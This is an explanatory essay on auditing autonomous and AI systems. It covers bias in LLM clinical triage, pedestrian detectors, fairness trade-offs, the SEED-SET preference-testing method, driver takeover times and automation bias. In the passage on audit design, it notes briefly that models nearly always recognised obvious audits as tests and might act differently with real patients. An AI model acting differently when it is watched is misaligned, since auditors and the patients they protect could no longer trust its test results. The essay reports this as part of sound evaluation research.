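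Bias may be more persistent for characteristics other than race. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that three Chinese models more often referred elsewhere patients who belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested ten models on children's cases and found that sensitivity to the patient's background did not consistently fall with model size or medical training.

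### Telling bias from noise

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer in a counterfactual test doesn't prove bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical program ten times on unchanged cases, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

For a yes-or-no decision, they show that the expected share of changed answers is

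$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + n_B) + \delta^2$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the shares that change when the tester repeats the question for the same group, and $\delta$ is the difference between the groups in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model recommends admission for 50% of men and 60% of women with the same symptoms. Repeating the question changes the answer 50% of the time for men and 48% for women. Changing the patient's sex changes it 50% of the time, only one point above the average of the two. A bias of 10 points almost vanishes, so testers should also count how often the changes go each way.

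In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited five models on 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records. When they swapped each patient's sex and first name, every model changed its urgency rating in at least 9.9% of cases, above the 5% allowed for noise. But they measured noise directly for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, by repeating 500 cases.

The study contains a rough measure of noise for the others too. One of its prompts removed the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral, which should make the two versions of each case identical. Any remaining disagreement is therefore probably noise.

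| Model | Ratings that changed with sex and name | Ratings that changed with identity removed | Changes against women per change against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

On this reading, swapping the patient's sex and name changed DeepSeek's ratings no more often than repeating the question did. But the woman's version got the less urgent rating in about 8% of pairs and the man's in about 4%, which is good evidence of bias. For chest pain, 91 changes went against women and 10 against men. Gemini's ratings depended heavily on the patient's identity, but the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Mistral's high rate of changed answers may be entirely noise.

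The choice of names also adds noise to the results. In the pain study, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name in the test, the researchers might have reported a bias that another white man's name would not have reproduced.

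A test can also fail to detect bias because of its design. When Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score in a trial run, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses, so there was little judgement for bias to affect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared names in hiring, lending and triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as a test, so they may behave differently with real patients.

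### Predicting cost instead of need

Software that predicts its target accurately can still treat people very unequally. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave the Black patients lower scores.

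For example, suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $8,000 because the second patient has more trouble getting appointments. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will turn away the second patient, who already gets less care, even if both predictions are exactly right.

The algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have affected its scores. A group test comparing its predictions with actual costs could also have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with measures of illness. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

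The same weakness affects other outcome measures. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the hospital admission rates of women and men to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency level differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But these similar rates don't show equal treatment if hospital staff, who decide whom to admit, are slower to admit women who are equally ill.

### Which pedestrians a car detects

For cars, the group test usually compares how often a camera-based detector misses people from different groups in street photographs. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average for pedestrians with darker skin. Time of day and partly hidden pedestrians did not fully explain the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors and found that they missed children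 about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Detection accuracy also differed between men and women at night.

These are error rates for single images, so they don't translate directly into collision rates. A car takes many images as it approaches, and one detection may be enough. But the misses are not independent, since a child who is hard to see in one image is probably hard to see in the next. Late detection also matters, because at 25 miles an hour a half-second delay leaves the car nearly 6 metres less in which to stop.

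There is less evidence about wheelchair users. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described testing driving models on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models chose to drive into her. After training on more examples of wheelchairs, they did so with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs move forwards. This is an anecdote, not a published experiment, but it shows how adding data about a group can fail to help its unusual members.

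Robotaxis generally combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should reduce gaps that arise from darkness or poor contrast. It probably helps less with detecting children, because a person with half the visible area returns about half as many laser points at the same distance. The camera studies can't show how much of either gap remains in a complete vehicle.

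Robotaxi operators do not appear to publish detection rates by pedestrians' age, skin tone or disability. Crash records are a poor substitute because collisions with pedestrians are too rare to compare small groups. A higher collision rate for children could also reflect how often they run into the road, not how well the car detects them. A more direct test would move dummies of an adult, a child and a wheelchair user along the same path in front of the car, on a track or in a realistic simulation, and record how far away the car is when it detects each one and when it begins to brake.

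### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Even a tester with perfect data has to decide which errors should be equal. Suppose software raises an alarm for patients it considers emergencies. In a given group, let $b$ be the share of patients who have an emergency (the base rate), $m$ the share of emergencies it misses, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of other patients who set off an alarm. The predictive value $v$ is the share of alarms that are correct:

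$$v = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

Rearranging gives

$$f = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $m$ but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. With a predictive value of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.2, 1,000 patients in each group come out like this:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 | 200 |
| Emergencies caught | 80 | 160 |
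| Emergencies missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Patients without an emergency | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A healthy person in the second group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the first. Equalising the false-positive rates at 8.9%, with the miss rate still at 0.2, would cut the second group's false alarms to about 71. Its predictive value would then be 69%, against 50% in the first group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ, apart from extreme cases such as software that makes no errors. More data or a better algorithm can reduce all the errors but can't remove the conflict while errors remain.

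The argument for equal miss rates is that a missed emergency can kill someone, while a false alarm usually wastes time and money. But a developer can equalize miss rates by making the software worse for the group it serves better. Equal false-alarm rates matter more when a false alarm does harm, for example by sending someone for an unwanted psychiatric assessment.

Clinicians have reason to prefer equal predictive value, because an alert is then equally likely to be correct whichever group the patient belongs to. If alerts were wrong more often for one group, staff might learn to ignore them. However, any bias in the recorded outcomes also biases this measure, as happened with the cost-based algorithm. Another option is to rate the same proportion of each group as urgent. This is useful when the outcome records are unreliable, but it would be a mistake for the two groups in the table, since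 one has twice as many emergencies.

For triage, it seems best to start with the miss rate within each illness and report false alarms alongside it. The counterfactual test is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on base rates. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek rated women and men as urgent at rates only 2.4 percentage points apart, within the study's limit of 5, so comparing those rates alone would have missed the bias in its chest pain ratings.

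### What corrections cost

Young and Matthews tried two simple corrections in *EQUITRIAGE*. In one, they told the model to ignore demographics, and in the other, they removed the patient's name, age and sex. The table shows how well each model agreed with the hospital's nurses, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Identity removed |
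|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.446 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.208 |

Agreement with the nurses fell in nine of the ten comparisons. Removing identity lowered agreement partly because it removed age, which doctors need, since chest pain is more worrying at 75 than at 25. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the nurses may share the bias the correction is meant to remove.

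The instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio of changes against women to changes against men from 1.34 to 1.10, with no trade-off. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek, whose ratio went from 2.15 to 2.12. With GPT-4.1 Nano, swapping the patient's sex and name changed 38.1% of ratings after the instruction, up from 9.9% without it. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender, but they did not measure how much the new prompt increased noise. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases in the Mount Sinai study.

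Asking the model to reason step by step has produced conflicting results. Lee and colleagues found that it generally reduced bias, although GPT-4o's differences between combinations of race and sex became significant. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with nurses for all five models. Gemini gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, compared with 1.6% under the ordinary prompt. A change that extreme could result from an error in how the researchers extracted the answers, so it is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning.

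Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer makes its decisions more consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that five attempts removed 39% of the noise, using five times as much computation. Majority voting doesn't remove a consistent bias, and it may make one stronger. If a model rates men as urgent 60% of the time and women 40% of the time, taking the majority of five answers rates men as urgent 68% of the time and women 32% of the time.

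Correcting what an algorithm predicts can work better than adjusting its outputs. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. But this requires a good measure of health, which is harder to obtain than billing data.

A developer could make a self-driving car's detector more sensitive to small figures so that it misses fewer children. The car would also brake more often for bins, posters and shadows, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Before releasing such a change, the developer would need to measure both how many more children the car detects and how much more often it brakes unnecessarily.

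## Testing choices on which people's values differ

No measurement can settle how many extra rear-end collisions are worth accepting so that a car detects children more reliably. The same problem arises when a grid controller chooses which district keeps its power, or a rescue drone chooses whom to reach first. Testers can examine such choices, but only against a stated set of values. They look for situations in which those values conflict and check what the system does.

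### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

The best-known survey of such values is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked people online whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

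Critics object that cars almost never face such a choice. Himmelreich (2018) called these dilemmas extreme cases and pointed to the ordinary situations at every crossing, turn and junction. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, add that everyday driving redistributes risk among road users, and that a car can't avoid this just by braking. In their representative German survey, people were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, at least when answering a questionnaire, and did not simply want the car to minimise collisions.

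Everyday choices are also easier to test, because they imply a rate of exchange. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist now, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision, or wait 20 seconds for a wider gap that removes the risk. A car that always waits accepts

$$\frac{20 \text{ seconds}}{10^{-7}} = 2 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 56{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

of delay for each collision it prevents. A tester can work out this figure for many situations and ask cyclists, passengers and regulators whether they accept it. The numbers here are invented, and a real tester would need good estimates of very small risks.

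### How SEED-SET chooses its tests

Asking people about every possible situation would take too long. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, present a method for choosing which situations to simulate and compare. Adaptive stress testing needs a definition of failure before it starts, whereas SEED-SET learns what a stakeholder cares about as it goes along:

1. The tester fixes the version of the system, lists the settings that can vary between scenarios, and chooses the outcomes to measure, such as cost.
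2. An outcome model predicts those measures from the settings. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is usually greatest for scenarios unlike any already tested.
3. A preference model, also a Gaussian process, gives each set of outcomes a score. Nobody has to supply scores directly. An evaluator sees the outcomes of two scenarios and picks one, and the model infers scores that would explain the choices.
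4. An acquisition rule picks the next two scenarios. The simulator runs them, the evaluator compares the results, and both models update. The loop repeats until the testing budget runs out.

The preference model allows for inconsistent answers. If outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $h(y_1)$ and $h(y_2)$, the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h(y_1)-h(y_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

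where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ measures how noisy the choices are. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

The acquisition rule adds three terms for each candidate scenario:

- **Information about outcomes** is high when the outcome model is unsure what the system will do.
- **Information about preferences** is high when the likely outcomes are ones whose scores the preference model is unsure of.
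- **Expected preference** is high when the evaluator will probably favour the outcomes.

The first two terms make the search explore, and the third concentrates it on cases that matter to the stakeholder.

For an invented example, take a controller that decides which districts to cut off during a power shortage. A community group wants to see the cases that do most harm to the poorest district, so "preferred" means more harmful here. The rule scores four candidates:

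| Candidate scenario | Outcome information | Preference information | Expected preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evening shortage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Heatwave | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Slightly hotter heatwave | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Main line fails at night | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

It picks the line failure and the first heatwave. Choosing by expected preference alone would have given two nearly identical heatwaves. (SEED-SET scores pairs jointly, but the principle is the same.) In the simulator, the heatwave cuts power to 4,000 homes in the district for one hour, and the line failure cuts power to 300 for nine hours.

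Suppose the preference model scores the heatwave outcome at 1.5 and the line failure outcome at 0.9, with $\lambda = 1$. This gives a 66% probability that the evaluator will choose the heatwave. The evaluator chooses the line failure instead, so the model raises its scores for long outages, and the search is more likely to target them in the next round.

The three terms have equal weight, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the preference scores. If the scores in the table were three times as large, the two heatwaves would rank highest.

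### The grid, fire and routing experiments

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on three simulated problems, with the language model GPT-4o as the evaluator:

| Problem | What varied | Outcomes measured | What GPT-4o had to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Where to install local energy sources, and their power limits | Evenness of voltage, cost, service to rural or underserved areas, resilience | Better service to those areas, then lower cost |
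| Fire-fighting drone | Positions of buildings, trees and a petrol station | Chemical damage, fire damage, risk of spread | High chemical damage and high risk of spread |
| Traffic routing | Start and destination | Closeness to pedestrians and schools, length of route | Routes that were long and close to them |

The experiments compared SEED-SET with random sampling and with a single Gaussian process that predicts preferences directly from the settings. On a small grid with five connection points, the single process beat random sampling but not SEED-SET. On a grid with 30 connection points and 40 settings, it did not find good plans, and in the routing problem it got stuck on a mediocre solution. SEED-SET handled the larger grid better because its preference model only had to learn from four outcomes instead of 40 settings.

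Two other baselines, which learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios, failed on both grids. That comparison is a little unfair, since they are designed to predict preferences accurately rather than to generate tests. The last baseline, BOPE, learns preferences and chooses experiments in separate stages. Parashar and colleagues tried four versions of it on the small grid, and all ended with lower scores than SEED-SET.

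In the fire problem, using only the expected-preference term of the acquisition rule worked better than using only the two information terms, and using all three worked best.

SEED-SET found up to twice as many useful test cases as the baselines and covered the range of possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. The team's online guide, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, defines a useful case as one in the top 10% by preference score. The coverage measure uses the standard deviation of the settings tried, so two tight clusters far apart would score well even if nothing between them had been tested.

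The researchers wrote the formula for the preference score themselves, and it doesn't quite match GPT-4o's instructions. For the grid, the score is service to underserved areas minus half the cost. GPT-4o's instructions were to compare service first and consider cost only if the two service figures were within 0.5 of each other. A plan with service of 3 and a cost of 4 scores 1, while a plan with service of 2 and a cost of 1 scores 1.5, so the formula ranks the second plan higher even though GPT-4o should choose the first under its instructions. To check the formula, the team had GPT-4o compare many pairs of outcomes and converted its choices into chess-style ratings, which showed roughly the same trends. This supports the ranking of the methods, but the check didn't test whether people would agree with GPT-4o.

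The grid experiment was also closer to designing a grid than to searching for a controller's bad decisions, because its scenarios were equipment plans and the evaluator favoured good ones. A tester looking for neglected districts would have to reverse the criterion to favour bad plans, as in the fire and routing problems, where it favoured difficult cases.

### Where the assumptions can fail

SEED-SET assumes that the system does not change during testing. A software update can make the outcome model wrong, and the tester then has to run new simulations. The preference model may remain useful, though, because it depends on outcomes and not on the software that produced them.

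The method also needs a complete list of outcome measures at the start. If the list leaves out how many hours people on home ventilators go without power, the evaluator can't express a preference about it. Chuchu Fan, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the team wanted a systematic way to discover "unknown unknowns" (*Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*). SEED-SET can find unexpected combinations of the listed measures but, like falsification, can't find a harm that nobody has specified.

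Another assumption is that stakeholders answer honestly. A district's representative who expects the results to influence policy has a reason to choose whatever favours the district, even when they think the harm elsewhere is worse. The model would learn the exaggerated preference as if it were real.

Preferences also have to stay the same, which is doubtful. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often for difficult pairs. SEED-SET's noise term can account for random slips but not a real change of mind. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people, when asked for their reasons, changed their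 view of whether a patient's dependents should matter. A tester should probably give more weight to answers given after reflection than to those given when tired, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

### A language model in place of stakeholders

Parashar and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of people, partly because people get tired and inconsistent after hundreds of comparisons. They tested this substitution on the fire problem by changing the temperature (a setting for randomness), the prompt's wording, and the model. The average preference score stayed between 5.23 and 5.40, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 in each case.

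These checks show that the models apply a given criterion consistently, which is fairly easy, since a few lines of ordinary code could apply the grid rule. Instructions that leave room for judgement are a harder test. In another grid experiment, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. When the team removed cost from the utility operator's concerns, the search moved to plans with higher costs and better service to underserved areas. The result is sensible, but no one checked whether four real stakeholders would accept the compromise.

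The team's only comparison with human data used a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The team gave GPT-4o 12 real travellers as examples and had it pick which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real air travellers in travel time and party size, but their average wait was 87% longer and their average income 52% higher. Parashar and colleagues attribute these gaps to their simulator. The comparison covers group averages, so it can't show how often GPT-4o was right about an individual.

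Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that GPT-4o and other models agreed with most people on who should receive a kidney when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, but often disagreed with the majority in contested cases. The models' answers also varied less than people's. People gave a minority answer 17.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for GPT-4o, and the models rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option.

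Newer models can differ from people in the opposite direction. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared 12 models with people on cases where two patients needed a kidney and one patient's drinking, smoking or drug use might have contributed to the illness. Models and people held that patient about equally responsible for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models did so in 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most models chose at random and rated allocation by behaviour as unfair. That position is defensible, but a tester who used these models to represent public opinion would get the wrong answer.

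Larger models come closer to average human preferences, though slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas and found that the distance $D$ from human preferences falls with model size $S$ as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the target, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. The target was a worldwide average, which may not match any particular community.

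Evidence on how well models imitate individuals is mixed. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given detailed data about a person predicted that person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 from demographics alone and 0.629 from random answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a more favourable result: models that used interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 from demographics. That measure adjusts for how consistently people repeat their own answers.

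The way a tester describes a case can also affect the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) analysed 129,156 judgments by four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. SEED-SET's prompts reduce this risk by presenting outcomes mainly as numbers, but this omits details that might influence a person.

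The error rates in these studies don't apply directly to SEED-SET, because the studies mostly asked models for their own judgement or for a prediction, while SEED-SET gives its evaluator written criteria. A sensible compromise would be to have the model make most of the comparisons and real stakeholders answer a sample that includes the close ones. Dickerson and colleagues also found that people's choices can train much simpler software. After training on 3,960 human decisions, the best of four small language models predicted 76.7% of new ones, up from 58.0%, but an ordinary decision tree reached 77.6%. MIT News reports that the SEED-SET team still has to run a user study to see whether its scenarios help with real decisions.

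### Workshops and formal rules

Structured workshops can supply what SEED-SET takes as given, namely the list of things that matter. Menon, Carta and Foerster, in *EETAS*, describe a process for use early in a system's design:

1. Developers describe the system to a group that includes future users, regulators and members of the public.
2. Teams choose relevant principles from a set of cards, such as "obeys human commands" or "maintains data privacy", and can add their own.
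3. Each team invents scenarios in which two principles conflict. For example, a user might tell a care robot not to remind them about their medication. Prompts such as "too much", "not enough" and "unequally", adapted from plant hazard studies, help teams find conflicts.
4. Teams swap scenarios and look for conditions that would make different outcomes acceptable, such as telling users in advance how the robot will behave. They earn points for finding conditions that make at least two different balances acceptable.

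In a pilot with fewer than 20 people, those without a robotics background rated their own understanding of ethical trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 afterwards. The pilot had no control group, and 93% of participants had a background in design. It also skipped the hazard-study prompts and used an invented robot, so it did not show that the process leads to a better product.

A workshop produces conditions for designers, but an automated test also needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether the system passed. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose oracles for three schools of ethics. The duty-based oracle gives each action a value and passes the system if

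$$\text{value of best available action} - \text{value of action taken} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. In their example, blocking an ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another vehicle falls 0.5 short of the best action, so it fails if the tolerance is smaller than that. If the only way to clear the road is to hit a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance is the best action and the car passes.

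The consequentialist oracle adds up the effects on everyone involved, which can reverse the verdict. Suppose that blocking the ambulance delays it by a few seconds and raises the patient's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. If the tester counts a death as 10,000 units of harm and a damaged car as two, the expected harm from the delay is one unit, so blocking the ambulance is better than damaging the car. The virtue-based oracle compares the car's behaviour with that of an ideal driver. A developer might model this driver from driving logs, using accidents as negative examples.

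Instead of choosing between these theories, Akintunde and colleagues suggest showing stakeholders a selection of passes and failures and adjusting the oracle whenever someone disputes a verdict. The process ends when a stakeholder agrees with the verdicts, even if the system fails many of the tests. Stakeholders may end up with different oracles, which they can use to find the cases they disagree about. The framework was only a proposal when they published it, and they had yet to implement it for driverless cars.

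## Testing whether people can intervene

An autonomous system in use will sometimes be about to do something it shouldn't, and a person may have to stop it. This works only if there is enough time for the system to signal a problem, for the person to notice, understand, decide and act, and for the system to carry out the command. Testers can time each step separately to see which takes the longest.

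Take a driver who is reading while software drives at 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second). A stationary lorry is seven seconds ahead, at 194 metres, when the software detects it. The times below are invented:

| Step | Seconds | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Software sounds the alarm | 0.3 | 8 m |
| Driver notices | 0.5 | 14 m |
| Driver looks up and understands | 1.4 | 39 m |
| Driver decides to brake | 0.6 | 17 m |
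| Foot reaches the pedal | 0.6 | 17 m |
| Brakes take hold | 0.3 | 8 m |
| Total | 3.7 | 103 m |

Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 64 metres, so the car stops with 27 metres to spare, which is about one second of travel at the original speed. A driver who needs two seconds longer hits the lorry at 66 km/h. On a wet road, where the car slows at only 4 m/s², even the first driver hits it at 22 km/h. In general, the steps before braking have to satisfy

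$$t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{response}} \le T - \frac{v}{2a}$$

where $T$ is the time to the obstacle at the current speed $v$, and $a$ is the deceleration. Here the limit is 7 − 2.3 = 4.7 seconds.

Plant operators usually have more time. At 2 percentage points a minute, the level in the tank from the earlier example would take four and a half minutes to rise from an alarm at 85% to 94%, the latest point for closing the valve. That is plenty for an operator who knows what to do, but perhaps not for one who first phones a colleague, as the ENEOS operators did.

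### Credit for the driver in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars' electrical and electronic systems, builds the driver's ability to intervene into its risk ratings. Engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- **Severity** runs from S0 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means a situation that arises on almost every drive.
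- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C2 at least 90% could. C3 covers everything worse.

Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For ratings of 1 and above, the standard's table matches the sum of the three numbers, so 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A fault rated S3 and E4 therefore needs level C if it is rated C2, and level D if it is rated C3. Level D allows about one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and level C allows about one in 10 million, so an optimistic claim about drivers can make the hardware target ten times looser.

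Such a claim can rest on little evidence. The standard accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed as adequate support for C2. By the $3/n$ bound, that result shows only that at least 85% of drivers would cope. Showing that at least 99% would cope requires testing about 300 drivers with no failures.

A driverless car may have nobody who can intervene. Koopman and Wagner note that a passenger may be asleep or have no emergency controls, and they question how much credit to give a "big red button". They also ask whether an independent emergency shutdown system could be given that credit instead, or whether the standard should have a new "C4" rating. C3 seems too mild for an empty car, since it includes faults that most drivers could handle. Even at C3, an S3, E4 fault that was rated C1 with a driver rises from level B to level D without one.

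### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees, so the measurement excludes any further time the driver needs to make the car safe.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated vehicles. One analysis it cites covered 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, gave an average of only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because test drivers are paid to watch the road.

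Designing for the average driver leaves slower ones in danger. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to intervene, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in ten would need more than 6.7 seconds, and many experiments give distracted drivers a total of seven seconds.

A longer warning before a takeover can make drivers' reactions slower but safer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. It also cites work that found drivers were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. The studies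 they tabulate imply a buffer of about six seconds, but in eight of the 11 studies the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the best buffer could be longer.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical simulator study. Volunteers at Delft University of Technology did a memory task in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. Between 30 and 60 seconds into automated driving, the car signalled them to take over. Each person did this nine times, across three traffic densities and three levels of task difficulty. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar design and scores takeovers on reaction time, the driver's own rating and objective measures of the driving. These scores can conflict, for example when a driver keeps a large gap only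 by braking abruptly.

Volunteers who know that a request to take over will come within a minute are probably more alert than someone whose car has driven without trouble for months. Results also depend on who volunteers. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Results from a panel of young engineers may therefore be a poor guide to how the car's customers would respond.

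In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two Level 2 cars on a test track to recreate two real crashes in which the driver had relied too heavily on the software. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run. The researchers treated other warnings as takeover requests instead, and concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering. They tested only two experienced drivers who knew the procedure, so ordinary drivers may well need longer.

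### Sixteen crashes with an operator in the seat

Professional operators don't always take over in time either. In May 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer that operates in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury. In every crash, Avride's software was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. Cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead, or struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

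Avride replied that its cars were mostly moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events, according to Carrier Management (2026). Other road users' actions can't explain the collisions with stationary objects, and low speed should have given the operators more time to intervene.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), says that sudden sideways moves could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The software could make these moves "with high confidence", so low confidence would not trigger a request for help. If a car moves sideways at 1 metre a second towards a vehicle 1 metre away, the operator has one second for the whole intervention, from noticing the move to correcting the car's path.

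Avride had already restricted such moves through updates that reached the whole fleet by late April. It then began adding a collision warning for operators. The restrictions deal with the cause. The warning helps only if it comes early enough, and the filing doesn't give its lead time. NHTSA's count also leaves out the crashes that operators prevented, so it can't show how often they succeed. Avride's records of near misses and takeovers could help show this.

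### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians usually have more than one second to respond, but they can still fail to understand the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Researchers test for it by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and counting how often people notice the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The suggestions' error rate was artificially high,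 but rarer errors could be harder to catch because people get used to agreeing.

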